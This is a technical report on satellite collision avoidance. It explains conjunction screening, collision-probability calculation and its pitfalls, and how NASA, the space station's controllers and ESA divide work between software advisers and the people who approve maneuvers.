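# Collision Avoidance in Orbit: Automated Advice, Human Decisions and Autonomous Maneuvers

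## How a close approach becomes a warning

Satellite collision avoidance is the practice of predicting when two objects in orbit will pass close to each other and, if the risk is high enough, moving one of them out of the way. Radars and telescopes track the objects, computers predict where each will be over the coming days, and the operator of a working satellite gets a message when something is expected to pass near it. The predicted close approach is called a conjunction, and the object approaching the operator's satellite is called the secondary object. The secondary object may be another working spacecraft, a spent rocket stage or a fragment of one.

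Operators can be warned only about objects that somebody tracks. Budoni, Thorn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Collision Avoidance NorthStar’s Solution for Safe and Efficient Satellite Operations*, cite European Space Agency figures of more than 39,000 regularly tracked objects and over a million pieces of debris larger than one centimeter. According to NASA's (2026) handbook of best practices for spacecraft operators, the US military's catalog covers objects in low orbits only down to about 10 centimeters.

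Most satellite operators rely on software on the ground to predict close approaches days in advance. Two objects in low orbit can close on each other at more than 10 kilometers per second, so a spacecraft that first detected a fragment 100 kilometers away could have less than ten seconds to move. The ground software is advisory. It finds and ranks risks and sometimes proposes a maneuver, but a person decides what to do. The main exception is Starlink, SpaceX's fleet of internet satellites, which plan and carry out avoidance maneuvers without a person approving each one. Starlink performs so many maneuvers that most avoidance maneuvers may happen without individual human approval, even though most operators leave the decision to a person.

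A collision in 2009 led the US military to extend its screening to all working satellites. On February 10 of that year, Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a derelict Russian military satellite, collided 789 kilometers above Siberia at 11.7 kilometers per second. Cosmos 2251 had gone out of service in 1995 and had no propulsion, so only Iridium 33 could have moved. One calculation had put the expected miss distance at 584 meters. The collision left more than 2,000 large fragments in the catalog.

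### Tracking and screening

NASA divides collision avoidance into screening, risk assessment and mitigation. This report adds tracking as a first step and splits mitigation into choosing, authorizing and executing a maneuver, because people and software share the work differently in each. To illustrate the six steps, suppose an operator flies a survey satellite at an altitude of about 700 kilometers. On Monday, a computer predicts that a fragment of an old rocket will pass close to the satellite at noon on Friday.

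The fragment's predicted path comes from the Space Surveillance Network, the US military's worldwide set of radars and telescopes. Most of these sensors have other duties, and nobody can simply order a new observation of a piece of debris. Each sensor gets a prioritized list of objects and observes those it can detect in the time available. Software fits an orbit to the observations and extends it into the future. A military analyst who finds too few observations of an object can raise its priority or assign more sensors to it.

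Every orbit computed this way comes with a covariance, a set of numbers describing how uncertain the position and velocity are, and in which directions. The errors are usually largest along the direction of flight, because a small mistake in the estimated speed or air drag adds up with every revolution.

A satellite's operator knows things about it that radar cannot measure, most importantly whether it is going to fire its thrusters. The operator therefore submits an ephemeris, a table of the satellite's predicted positions and velocities that includes the effects of planned maneuvers. NASA recommends that the table cover seven days for satellites in low orbit and that operators update it at least daily, or three times a day below 500 kilometers, where drag is stronger and predictions become inaccurate sooner. Operators can automate all of this, and their engineers then mostly check that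 the files are sent and that the uncertainties in them are realistic.

Screening means comparing one predicted trajectory with those of other objects to find conjunctions. For US operators and many others, the 19th Space Defense Squadron of the US Space Force does this at Dahlgren, Virginia. Its software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along the satellite's predicted path and flags every object that enters the ellipsoid. The squadron compares the operator's ephemeris with the full catalog and with the ephemerides of other operators. It also screens the orbit it has derived from its own tracking of the satellite, but that orbit leaves out planned maneuvers.

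For each conjunction, the software then finds the time of closest approach, when the two objects should be nearest each other, and writes a conjunction data message, the standard warning file. The message gives the predicted position and velocity of both objects at closest approach, both covariances, and sometimes a collision probability. The operator of the survey satellite downloads it from space-track.org, the military's website for this purpose.

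The screening ellipsoid is far larger than the zone of real danger, because a larger volume also shows the operator which neighbors a maneuver might bring too close. It also generates many more messages. Current methods produce millions of warnings a year, as Budoni and colleagues note, and many of them call for no action. Screening adds delay as well, because the squadron screens every eight hours and an operator whose file just misses one run may wait up to 16 hours for a result. NASA gives the example of an ephemeris that is already 12 hours old when the operator submits it. After eight hours for screening and two for analysis, the operator is deciding on data almost a day old.

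### Assessing the risk

The squadron finds conjunctions, but the operator, or specialists working on the operator's behalf, are responsible for judging how dangerous each one is. The usual measure is the collision probability, the modeled chance that the two objects touch. Software computes it from the miss distance, the covariances and the size of the objects.

The standard calculation reduces a meeting in three dimensions to a problem on a flat surface. At a closing speed of several kilometers per second the encounter is over almost at once, and over so short a time both paths are nearly straight. Only the plane at right angles to the relative velocity then matters, because a miss in that plane is a miss altogether. The two position uncertainties combine into one ellipse in the plane, and the two bodies into one disc whose radius R is the sum of their radii. If x and y are the predicted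 miss distances along the two axes of the ellipse, and σx and σy the standard deviations along those axes, the collision probability is

Pc = 1/(2πσxσy) · ∬ exp[−½((u − x)²/σx² + (v − y)²/σy²)] du dv,

where the integral runs over the disc u² + v² ≤ R². In words, it adds up all the probability that lies on the disc.

When the disc is small compared with the ellipse, the probability density hardly changes from one edge of the disc to the other. It is then enough to multiply the density at the center by the disc's area, πR², which gives

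Pc ≈ R²/(2σxσy) · exp[−½(x²/σx² + y²/σy²)].

Suppose Wednesday's message for the survey satellite gives R = 10 m, σx = 200 m, σy = 50 m, and a predicted miss of x = 600 m and y = 20 m. The factor in front is 100/20,000, or 0.005. The exponent is −½(9 + 0.16), or −4.58, so the exponential is about 0.0103. The product, which is the collision probability, is about 5 in 100,000. Operators prepare or perform an avoidance maneuver when this probability exceeds their maneuver threshold, which most set at 1 in 10,000. This case is just below that threshold.

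The flat calculation fails when objects pass each other slowly, as they often do in geostationary orbit, the high orbit where satellites keep pace with Earth's rotation. Their paths then curve during the encounter, and uncertainty in their velocity affects the result. Budoni and colleagues report two studies, of about 80,000 and 1.73 million conjunctions, in which the flat method differed strongly from a three-dimensional one in 5.6 and 5.3 percent of cases. Their software, made for the tracking company NorthStar, first checks whether the simple assumptions hold and uses the more computationally intensive method only if they do not. The most direct alternative is to simulate the encounter many times with randomly varied starting positions and count the collisions. Estimating a probability near 1 in 10,000 to within 10 percent takes about a million runs, so agencies use simulation mainly to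 check the faster formulas.

### Why operators wait, and when a low number misleads

By Thursday, radars have tracked the fragment again. If the predicted miss is unchanged and both uncertainties have halved, to 100 and 25 meters, the factor in front of the exponential rises fourfold because the probability is concentrated in a smaller area. But the exponential itself shrinks far more, because the 600-meter miss is now six standard deviations instead of Wednesday's three. The collision probability falls to about 2 in 10 billion.

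A modeled collision probability of 5 in 100,000 implies that 99,995 out of 100,000 such encounters end in a miss, so better observations will nearly always push the estimate toward zero. NASA confirms that additional tracking reduces most conjunctions to a low level of risk before the time of closest approach. An operator who waits will often find that no maneuver is needed.

Thursday's observations could instead have moved the predicted miss to 50 meters in one direction and 10 in the other. With the same halved uncertainties, the probability would then have jumped to about 1.6 in 100.

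The other end of the scale can be misleading. In the table, the miss distance stays at 600 and 20 meters, and only the tracking quality changes.

| σx | σy | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 25 m | about 2 in 10 billion |
| 200 m | 50 m | about 5 in 100,000 |
| 400 m | 100 m | about 4 in 10,000 |
| 4,000 m | 1,000 m | about 1 in 100,000 |

Somewhat worse tracking raises the probability, here to four times the usual threshold. Very bad tracking lowers it again, because the probability is spread over so large an area that very little of it can fall on any disc 10 meters in radius, wherever the fragment really is. Analysts call this dilution. The probability in the bottom row is lower than Wednesday's, even though the operator knows far less about where the fragment will pass. An operator who looked only at the threshold would stand down in both cases.

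A competent risk assessment therefore also examines the data behind the collision probability. Newman and Hejduk (2024), in *Automating Maneuvers*, warn that the probability alone is often not enough, and that a maneuver based on poor data can make the approach more dangerous. Software can easily check whether an object's orbit has to be projected further ahead than the period its observations cover. If it does, NASA under most conditions considers the object insufficiently tracked and the result no basis for a maneuver. It is less clear what to do instead. The military may be able to get more observations, and some operators use more conservative measures of risk.

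### Choosing, approving and flying a maneuver

In the unlucky case on Thursday, the collision probability is 1.6 in 100. The operator then needs an avoidance maneuver, a change of trajectory that reduces that probability.

The choice is mainly whether to maneuver early or late. A small push changes the time a satellite takes to orbit the Earth, and the effect grows with each revolution, so an early maneuver can be gentle. A late maneuver has to be larger to reduce the risk by the same amount, and it disrupts the satellite's work more. However, an operator who waits has a good chance of finding that no maneuver is needed. NASA gives no formula for deciding and notes that practical matters, such as whether staff will be available later, often settle the choice. Its advice on the size of the maneuver is firmer. It recommends reducing the collision probability to about a thirtieth of the threshold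 or lower, because reductions beyond that point add less and less to the satellite's safety over its lifetime.

Software can do much of the search for a maneuver. In NorthStar's system, as Budoni and colleagues describe it, an algorithm tries many candidate maneuvers and keeps those that no other candidate beats on every count. The operator picks one from this set. A slower, more exact optimization then turns the choice into thruster commands that respect the satellite's limits. Before sending the commands, the operator should put the planned maneuver into a new ephemeris and submit it for screening, because a path that avoids one fragment may lead toward another object.

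Most operators leave authorization entirely to people. Someone responsible for the mission weighs the collision risk against the state of the thrusters, the opportunities to communicate with the satellite and the interruption of its work. They must decide by what NASA calls the maneuver commitment point, the last moment at which a decision still leaves time to act. If the secondary object is a working satellite, its operator may be planning a maneuver too, and the two maneuvers together can put the satellites on a worse course than if neither had moved. The two teams then have to make contact, agree on which satellite moves, and keep the other on its published path until the encounter is over. The survey satellite's operator doesn't need to coordinate with another team because the secondary object is a rocket fragment.

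Carrying out the maneuver is mostly automatic again. Engineers transmit the commands, and the spacecraft's computer fires the thrusters at the set time. A satellite without thrusters can sometimes shift its path slightly by turning to increase or reduce air resistance. The operator also reports the maneuver to the military, which helps the trackers look for the change and update the satellite's catalog entry.

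### Who sends the warnings

The US military is still the main source of conjunction data. NASA describes the military's catalog as the basis for nearly all conjunction assessment, and advises operators to use at least the military's free service, even if they also pay for another. Several other organizations work alongside the military.

The US government wants a civilian service to take over the routine work. A 2018 space policy directive gave the task to the Department of Commerce, whose Office of Space Commerce is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space, or TraCSS. The system was still a pilot in late 2026. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026), 94 organizations with over 15,635 satellites were using it in December, up from 17 organizations in February, and 14 governments had accounts to follow satellites affiliated with their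 countries. SpaceX is a pilot user and probably accounts for much of the satellite total.

One obstacle is the budget, which was holding TraCSS in its pilot phase in August, according to Jewett's (2026) report from a small-satellite conference, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*. A month earlier, Taylor Jordan, director of the Office of Space Commerce, had told a House subcommittee that work was continuing on 2026 funds while the office explored how to structure and fund the program in future, according to the news site FedScoop. For now, TraCSS runs in parallel with the military's service. The military is eventually supposed to stop sending routine warnings, but the office's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions* give no date for this, and the office wants to deal with known risks in the system before it publishes a new schedule.

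TraCSS appeals to operators that maneuver often because it is fast. A May 2025 update let test users submit an ephemeris at any time and get results within two to five minutes, according to Via Satellite's *Office of Space Commerce Releases Update to TraCSS Beta With On-Demand Screening* (2025). With the military's eight-hour cycle, checking three alternative maneuvers one after another can take a whole day.

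The European Union Space Surveillance and Tracking service goes a step further than the American squadron. It assesses risk for its member operators, as Newman and Hejduk note. Britain's own national center recorded 1,186 collision risks to UK-licensed satellites in October 2026, up from 1,049 in September. Military Technologies' *UK space operations centre reports steady risks and more collision warnings* (2026) adds that the October figure was still below the average of the preceding twelve months. These figures count warnings and give little indication of how often operators had to move a satellite.

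Commercial firms sell screening, risk assessment and maneuver advice. Some run their own sensors, but many use the US military's data. Warnings from two companies may therefore come from the same radar observations, so operators should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

SpaceX's Stargaze service observes passing objects with the star trackers on Starlink satellites, small cameras normally used to determine which way a satellite is pointing. The company screens participating operators' satellites for close approaches free of charge. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026) relays a report by the trade publication Breaking Defense that SpaceX has agreed to supply these observations to the US military in return for access to the military's high-accuracy catalog. Industry sources worry that the exchange will put other tracking firms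 at a disadvantage. SpaceX says Stargaze does not track every object in the public radar catalogs.

### How much an operator delegates

Operators differ in how many of the six steps they automate. In the least automated setups, software delivers a conjunction data message and people do the rest. In more automated ones, software also sorts the messages, computes probabilities and flags bad data, so an analyst sees a handful of cases rather than hundreds. Some software, such as NorthStar's, also proposes maneuvers. In all these setups, the software only advises and a person must approve each action, which engineers call having a human in the loop.

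The decisive change comes when people supervise maneuvers instead of approving each one. The software selects a maneuver and sends the command unless a person monitoring it, called a human on the loop, intervenes. This counts as an autonomous maneuver because nobody has to approve it individually. How useful the supervision is depends on the number of maneuvers and the time available to review each one. One person can follow three maneuvers a week in detail, but not hundreds a day. In the most automated systems, nobody reviews individual maneuvers, and engineers make the judgments beforehand when they write the threshold and other rules into the software.

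The computer's location does not determine whether people approve a maneuver. An onboard computer commanded the survey satellite's thrusters to fire, but people had chosen and approved the maneuver. Software in a control center can also plan and transmit a maneuver without anyone's approval. Newman and Hejduk regard the old distinction between onboard and ground as nearly meaningless for large fleets, because laser links can keep the satellites in almost constant contact with one another and with the ground. They ask instead whether people review and approve individual actions, and whether the calculation uses current information about satellites outside the fleet.

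Some operators of large constellations first assumed that their satellites could make safe decisions without fresh outside information, but they abandoned the idea as more such fleets went into orbit. If a satellite plans its own maneuver and flies it unannounced, operators of nearby satellites have only an outdated ephemeris for it. NASA therefore asks operators of autonomous satellites to publish each planned maneuver early enough for screening. Even if the software chooses a maneuver in seconds, the military's current screening cycle means publishing it up to 16 hours before the thrusters fire.

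## NASA: software and analysts advise, mission teams decide

Software sorts collision warnings for NASA's robotic spacecraft, specialists interpret them, and the team that runs each spacecraft decides whether to move it. People make this decision for all but a few experiments, such as the Starling satellites. The specialists belong to the Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis program (CARA) at the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, which looked after about 80 spacecraft in June 2026 (Newman 2026, *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft*).

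CARA's methods come from human spaceflight. After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA and the US military began predicting close approaches to protect the Space Shuttle. Protecting the International Space Station later required collision probabilities, but the military's catalog at the time had no usable covariances. NASA and the military therefore developed the more precise catalog that the military screens against today, according to NASA's August 2026 handbook. CARA began adapting the process for robotic missions in 2005.

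### Who does what

Different people handle screening, risk assessment and mitigation, the handbook's three phases. NASA contractors called orbital safety analysts do the screening in the military's operations center at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. They use the same data as the military's screeners but can tailor the output to NASA's needs. Spacecraft in low orbits get new results three times a day and all others twice a day, according to NASA's *Conjunction Risk Assessment*.

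At CARA, an automated tool processes these results and sends each mission an update on how its conjunctions are developing. Analysts then manually examine the cases that look dangerous. If a case needs a response, CARA helps the mission team compare maneuvers, and the team chooses, plans and flies one.

Under procedural requirements that NASA (2023) made binding on its own missions, the project manager responsible for a spacecraft decides whether to maneuver it. CARA's manager first determines which conjunctions pose a high risk and whether the tracking data are good enough to plan a maneuver, and CARA then makes a recommendation. A project manager who decides not to maneuver has to tell CARA, and NASA's chief engineer resolves disputes between them.

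CARA therefore cannot order a maneuver. But it has considerable influence before launch, because it must approve each mission's written agreement on how the two will work together. The agreement includes the mission's maneuver threshold, so the project manager and CARA argue about the acceptable level of risk long before a particular fragment approaches.

### From a week before to half a day before

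The usual timeline begins seven days before closest approach. Mashiku (2024), in *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA)*, gives the following steps.

| Time before closest approach | Collision probability | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 3 days | any | CARA monitors the conjunction and analyzes it internally |
| about 3 days | at or above the planning threshold | CARA notifies the mission and asks for its planning schedule |
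| about 2 days | 3 in 10 million or higher | The mission and CARA plan maneuvers, if the mission wishes |
| half a day or less | 1 in 10,000 or higher | The mission decides whether to go ahead |

Mission teams can start planning a maneuver at a collision probability more than 300 times lower than the 1 in 10,000 that calls for a decision to fly it. A team that waited for the higher probability could run out of time. NASA also requires missions to submit a proposed maneuver for screening at least 24 hours before they intend to execute it, with separate arrangements for emergencies. Teams normally finish planning a maneuver before they know whether they will need it.

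Suppose the invented survey satellite from the previous section belongs to NASA. The rocket fragment is still due at noon on Friday. The first warning arrives on Monday, and CARA watches the conjunction without asking the mission to do anything. On Tuesday, the collision probability is above the planning threshold, so CARA notifies the team.

On Wednesday, the probability of collision is 5 in 100,000, half the usual maneuver threshold but well above the level at which planning can begin. The team works out three possible burns and prepares an ephemeris for each. The analysts at Vandenberg screen all three, along with the path the satellite will follow without a burn. One burn would bring the satellite too close to another spacecraft on Saturday, and another would interrupt a week of observations. The team keeps the third, which would change the satellite's velocity by one centimeter per second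 at 2 a.m. on Friday, ten hours before the encounter.

By Thursday evening, better tracking has reduced the collision probability to 2 in 10 billion. The project manager calls off the burn, and the team submits a new ephemeris without it. If the probability had risen to 1.6 in 100, they would have approved the burn at the same meeting. Thursday's decision is easy either way, because both probabilities are far from the threshold. The harder choices came on Wednesday, when the team had to decide which burn to prepare and how much lost science to accept.

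Mashiku counts between 7 and 41 active interfaces among the people and systems involved in each real conjunction, and between 7 and 25 data transfers. Planning may take several rounds, since a mission can reject an option that CARA favors, or CARA can find a new risk in one that the mission prefers.

### Why 1 in 10,000 is not enough

Under NASA's binding rules, the baseline for acting is a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 at the maneuver commitment point, or a predicted miss distance smaller than the combined radius of the two objects. The 1 in 10,000 threshold is a convention. NASA defends it in the handbook as a workable balance between safety and disruption to missions, and notes that a more cautious mission can choose 1 in 100,000.

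It also suggests a looser threshold for operators with more dangerous conjunctions than they can avoid. They could estimate how much debris each collision would produce and accept a collision probability of up to about 1 in 1,000 when the estimate is very low, perhaps fewer than 50 pieces. With a single threshold, operators treat a collision that would damage one satellite the same as one that would litter an entire orbital region.

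Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, explains that NASA and the Defense Department expect to get different collision probabilities for the same close approach because they use different data. Neither value is wrong, but one can easily fall just above the threshold and the other just below it.

CARA's analysts therefore look first at the quality of the tracking. Some objects have no covariance, so analysts cannot compute a collision probability for them, but they can judge the risk by other methods. The handbook contains a set procedure for deciding whether data are good enough to act on, so much of this check already consists of applying rules.

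The geometry of the encounter matters too, as Newman and Hejduk point out. One reason is that the same burn can work well against one object and hardly at all against another. A forward push puts a satellite into a slightly higher and slower orbit, so it gradually falls behind its old schedule. For a nearly circular orbit, the accumulated shift along the path is roughly

s ≈ 3 · Δv · t,

where Δv is the change in speed and t the time since the burn. The survey satellite's push of one centimeter per second would have grown into a shift of about 1,080 meters after ten hours. If the fragment crosses the satellite's path at a right angle and at similar speed, roughly 760 meters of this shift lies across the line of approach and can separate the two objects.

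But if the fragment comes head-on, delaying the satellite only changes where along the line the two meet. The miss distance then depends mostly on the change in altitude, which for this push is never more than about 40 meters. The team would need a stronger burn, timed so that the satellite was near the highest or lowest part of its new path during the encounter. The team can't determine the fragment's direction of approach, or the burn it requires, from a collision probability.

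Analysts must also find out whether the secondary object can maneuver. The military's website records whether each satellite is active and able to maneuver, but these records are useful only if operators keep them up to date. If the object can maneuver, even a carefully computed collision probability may be misleading, because the other operator may be planning a maneuver too.

NASA has a few rules for deciding which spacecraft moves. NASA spacecraft traveling to or from their final orbits yield to active satellites already at their stations. Under an agreement with SpaceX, Starlink satellites maneuver to avoid NASA spacecraft. In other cases, the two teams have to agree on which spacecraft will move.

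The last check is whether the maneuver makes a collision with something else too likely. NASA asks missions to reduce the collision probability of the original conjunction to about 3 in a million without raising that of any other above 1 in 10,000. This standard is simple but crude. A maneuver that reduces one probability from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in a million and raises another from almost nothing to 9 in 100,000 would pass, even though it cuts the satellite's total risk by only a little more than half. A careful analyst would look for a better maneuver. Missions can instead plan around the combined risk of all their upcoming conjunctions, but NASA considers it generally acceptable to deal with just the one that exceeds the threshold.

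### Warnings, plans and canceled maneuvers

CARA's workload has grown quickly. At the end of 2023, according to Mashiku, conjunctions were up 40 percent from a year earlier and 250 percent from December 2020. The main causes were new satellites in the orbits that NASA's spacecraft use, and debris from objects breaking up.

These increases are in close approaches found by screening, and the number found depends partly on how large a volume analysts search. In March 2026, NASA changed its screening volumes to capture 99 percent of conjunctions with a collision probability above 1 in 10,000. NASA's *unique conjunction events* gives the old and new dimensions. The volume became about five times larger for orbits between 500 and 750 kilometers and shrank to a twenty-fifth of its former size for orbits between 1,200 and 2,000 kilometers. Counts from before and after the change are therefore hard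 to compare.

NASA calls the relatively few conjunctions that reach a mission team high-interest events. It sorts them into four tiers by the work they require: notifying the team, briefing it, planning a maneuver, and executing a maneuver or rescheduling one already planned for another reason. NASA's *CARA Status and Enhancements* (2017) lists a cumulative total of 1,512 such events for fourteen NASA and partner satellites. Of these, 927 (61 percent) required only notification, and 169 (11 percent) reached the top tier.

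The most detailed record comes from Aqua, a NASA satellite that observes Earth's water cycle. The figures below are from *EOS Aqua Mission Operations Status* (Guit, 2022).

| Year | High-interest events | Avoidance maneuvers planned | Avoidance maneuvers flown | Other maneuvers postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 14 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 16 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
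| 2022, to September 30 | 35 | planning for all 35 events | 0 | 0 |

Over almost five years, 107 events led to two avoidance maneuvers. The rise in events after 2019 may be partly due to a change of method. In October 2019, the office that flies Aqua began doing part of the analysis itself with its own ground software, the Collision Risk Management System. It had started developing the software because predicted close approaches kept increasing (NASA, 2017).

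In one of the 2022 events, an object with catalog number 40502 was due to pass Aqua at 04:49 GMT on August 9. The team planned and screened 19 possible maneuvers but flew none of them. Guit lists the event as "self-mitigated," meaning the risk subsided without any action by the satellite. Between May and October of that year, the team screened 159 maneuvers for 19 events, all of which were self-mitigated.

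Preparing the 159 maneuvers was useful because a team with one ready can wait for better tracking. But this preparation takes considerable staff time, which grows with the number of events even if no maneuvers are performed.

Even a good warning is useful only if the satellite can respond. On March 31, 2022, a power system fault put Aqua into safe mode, a reduced state of operation that protects the spacecraft, and it could not maneuver again until April 2. NASA requires missions to report such faults promptly because other operators may otherwise expect the satellite to get out of the way.

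Sometimes the best response to a close approach is to reschedule a maneuver already planned for another purpose. In January 2020, the team running Aura, Aqua's sister satellite, avoided a close approach by moving a routine orbit-raising burn to an earlier date (Fisher 2020). A system that only compared a probability with a threshold would not have identified this option, though a planning program with access to the mission's schedule might have.

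Comparing the final risk with the threshold takes very little judgment. If Aqua's team had followed a fixed rule of preparing a maneuver, waiting until half a day before closest approach and flying it only if the risk was still high, the outcome would probably have been the same nearly every time. People contribute more when they decide whether to trust the data, choose among maneuvers and weigh a small collision risk against using an aging thruster or losing observations. Guit's totals show only what the satellite did, not how often project managers reject CARA's recommendation.

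### The space station's written rules

For the International Space Station, NASA settles much more of the decision in advance through written rules. CARA is not involved. Flight controllers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston assess the risk, and their directorate also decides on maneuvers and carries them out. One of the controllers, the trajectory operations officer, monitors conjunctions and is the station's only contact with the military about them. The flight director, who leads the control team, has authority over the decision.

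The station's flight rules set two thresholds, which NASA has published. If the collision probability is above 1 in 100,000, controllers move the station unless this would seriously disrupt the mission. Above 1 in 10,000, they move it unless the maneuver would put the crew at greater risk. CARA usually uses the same 1 in 10,000 threshold for robotic missions, but there the mission's manager receives only a recommendation to weigh against other concerns.

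A maneuver designed for a particular conjunction takes about 30 hours to plan and execute. The station relies on its Russian thrusters or on the engines of a docked spacecraft, so Houston has to coordinate with Moscow and sometimes with other partners. For warnings that arrive too late for that, the partners have prepared a standard burn, the predetermined debris avoidance maneuver, which they can carry out within hours. In October 2014, they agreed to use one about six hours before a fragment of Cosmos 2251, the satellite destroyed in the 2009 collision, was due to pass.

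The standard burn saves time because engineers have already settled its size and procedure, but it may not be the best maneuver for avoiding a particular fragment. Controllers still have to check that the new path is safe.

The station made 40 avoidance maneuvers between 1999 and 2025, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News*, or about three every two years. The two most recent were predetermined maneuvers. The rate rises and falls with solar activity, probably because a more active Sun expands the upper atmosphere and drags more debris down through the station's orbit. NASA expects fewer maneuvers in the coming years as solar activity declines.

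The station's size also makes it more likely to reach a threshold. By the formula in the previous section, collision probability grows with the square of the combined radius as long as the uncertainty is much larger than the objects. A combined radius of 50 meters instead of 10 raises the probability 25-fold for the same miss distance and tracking. Aqua's collision probability might stay below 1 in 100,000 in an encounter that would require the station to move.

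The station's controllers have less freedom when deciding whether to maneuver than a robotic mission's manager, but someone still has to judge whether an exception applies: whether postponing a spacewalk or a docking is a serious disruption, or whether firing the thrusters would endanger the crew more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of a collision. Most of the judgment went into writing the rules. Engineers and managers decided in advance, when they had time to discuss it, how much risk to accept, so that a flight director with six hours left does not have to start from the beginning.

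## The European Space Agency: on-call analysts and plans to automate their work

The European Space Agency (ESA) divides the work much as NASA does for its robotic spacecraft. Software filters the warnings, analysts examine the few that look dangerous, and people decide whether to move a satellite. ESA is also trying to automate more of this work. By late 2026 it had ground software that proposes maneuvers and helps operators coordinate them, but most European systems for choosing maneuvers onboard the spacecraft were still designs or laboratory prototypes.

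The analysts work at ESA's Space Debris Office in Darmstadt, Germany, which has supported ESA's missions and some outside ones for about 20 years. Like NASA, they rely mainly on warnings from the US military. Under a 2014 agreement, the office receives messages that cover a larger volume around each satellite and a longer period ahead, according to *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC* (Schaus, Weber and colleagues, 2025).

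Each time a new message or ephemeris arrives, software computes the collision probability from the military's data, then repeats the calculation with ESA's own orbit for the satellite. If the result is above a threshold, the software drafts an avoidance maneuver. It also compares the satellite's path with other operators' ephemerides and with an internal catalog of objects from earlier warnings. A system introduced in 2024 runs many of these calculations in parallel, and analysts can monitor and control it from a phone.

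Urgent cases go to an analyst on call. The Sentinels, which ESA operates for the European Union's Earth observation program, have had their own collision avoidance team since January 2022. The automated alerts go to that team's dedicated phone. New members must pass a theory test and handle a simulated conjunction. After each case an analyst escalates, the procedure calls for a short report on what the team learned.

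According to ESA's *Automating collision avoidance* (2019), a typical satellite in low orbit received hundreds of alerts a week. About two a week needed an analyst's attention, often for hours, and the average satellite made slightly more than one avoidance maneuver a year. If "hundreds" means at least 200, software filtered out about 99 of every 100 alerts, and analysts then dismissed about 99 of every 100 that remained.

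ESA performed 28 avoidance maneuvers in 2018, according to its *Collision Warning* (2019). The rate was still about one every two weeks in April 2021, when Space.com published *Artificial intelligence is learning how to dodge space junk in orbit*. Starlink has grown greatly since then, so the number of alerts has probably risen.

ESA's teams typically start preparing a maneuver when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. Debris analysts work with the flight dynamics specialists, who calculate the satellite's orbit, and with the flight control team, which sends the commands. A push changes the satellite's altitude most on the opposite side of its orbit, so software plots how the probability would change with the size of a forward or backward push half an orbit before the encounter. The software can also search for the smallest push that meets a required probability or miss distance.

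This method deals with one conjunction at a time. If the proposed maneuver raises the risk of another collision above the threshold, an analyst has to adjust it and check again, sometimes repeatedly. ESA wants to replace this with a calculation that accounts for several conjunctions at once.

### Retiring Sentinel-1B

Analysts had to change their method when ESA retired Sentinel-1B, whose main instrument had failed in December 2021. To lower the satellite's orbit, controllers planned three burns every Tuesday and three every Thursday, with each set slowing it by 2.1 meters per second, more than a hundred times as much as a typical routine burn.

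Burns are never perfectly accurate. The analysts assumed a typical error of 1.5 percent, or about 3 centimeters per second for each set of burns. Such an error moves the satellite about 8 kilometers from its predicted position within a day, according to the formula in the previous section. A fragment that seemed far away before the burns could then be dangerously close.

The software allowed for this by enlarging the satellite's covariance. This was mathematically correct, but the greater uncertainty lowered the collision probability through the dilution described earlier. After the burns, engineers measured the satellite's real path and the uncertainty shrank again, so risky conjunctions sometimes appeared with little warning.

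The team therefore added a worst-case calculation. It shifts the satellite's predicted position forward or backward along its path, within limits based on past experience, to find the closest possible approach. Then it tries different realistic covariances and keeps the one that gives the highest collision probability. Analysts ran it before each set of burns and again afterward. If they found a danger, they first tried moving the burns slightly earlier or later, and canceled them only if that failed.

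Schaus and colleagues report that, over the whole campaign, the extra analysis led the team to change one set of burns because of a conjunction it would otherwise have missed. In another case, the analysis indicated a risk that never materialized. That is a modest benefit for work that came up twice a week, though preventing a single collision could have more than justified the effort. Software could now run the same calculation automatically, but analysts first had to notice that a correct formula was giving falsely reassuring results.

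### CREAM: software that proposes and negotiates

Coordination with other operators was even less automated. In 2019, when ESA moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus to avoid a Starlink satellite, operators still negotiated by email. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, called this "archaic" in ESA's *Predicted near miss between Aeolus and Starlink 44* (2019).

ESA's Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation (CREAM) program began in 2020. Its original aims included automating maneuver decisions, developing new ways to send commands to satellites, and creating protocols for coordination between operators. ESA wanted to test all three in orbit (*Update on ESA's Space Safety Programme and its Cornerstone on Collision Avoidance*, 2020). In 2019, ESA had suggested that the system might send orders directly to satellites at risk. Its later descriptions are more cautious. ESA (2022)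 gave the objective as demonstrating a "decision support system," which this report calls an advisory system.

AutoCA, ground software from the Spanish technology company GMV, is the part that advises a single operator. It groups incoming messages by conjunction, computes the collision probability, and uses machine learning to predict how the data will change. If the risk is high enough, it proposes several maneuvers within limits set by the operator, such as when the satellite can fire its thrusters or contact the ground. It then checks that the plan removes the risk. *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems* (Gugeanu, 2026) describes AutoCA as recommending maneuvers, so the operator still has to act on the advice.

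AutoSTM, the coordination platform, handles conjunctions between two working satellites. Operators, tracking services and mediators use it to exchange planned maneuvers and supporting data in standard formats. The software first identifies who is responsible for each satellite and applies agreed rules. If the rules do not resolve the case, programs acting for the two operators can negotiate. Researchers at TU Darmstadt have worked on a set of such rules for CREAM.

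*A Modular and Scalable Collision Avoidance System for Enhanced Satellite Autonomy* (Oliveira, Lourenço and colleagues, 2025) describes one method for this negotiation, which compares factors such as the fuel each satellite has used, its remaining lifetime, its distance from its intended orbit, and the cost of the maneuver. Each operator gives every factor a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the invented survey satellite in the example has two years of life left and the working satellite it is due to pass has ten. If both operators give remaining lifetime a high weight, the programs will tend to assign the maneuver to the satellite with ten years left.

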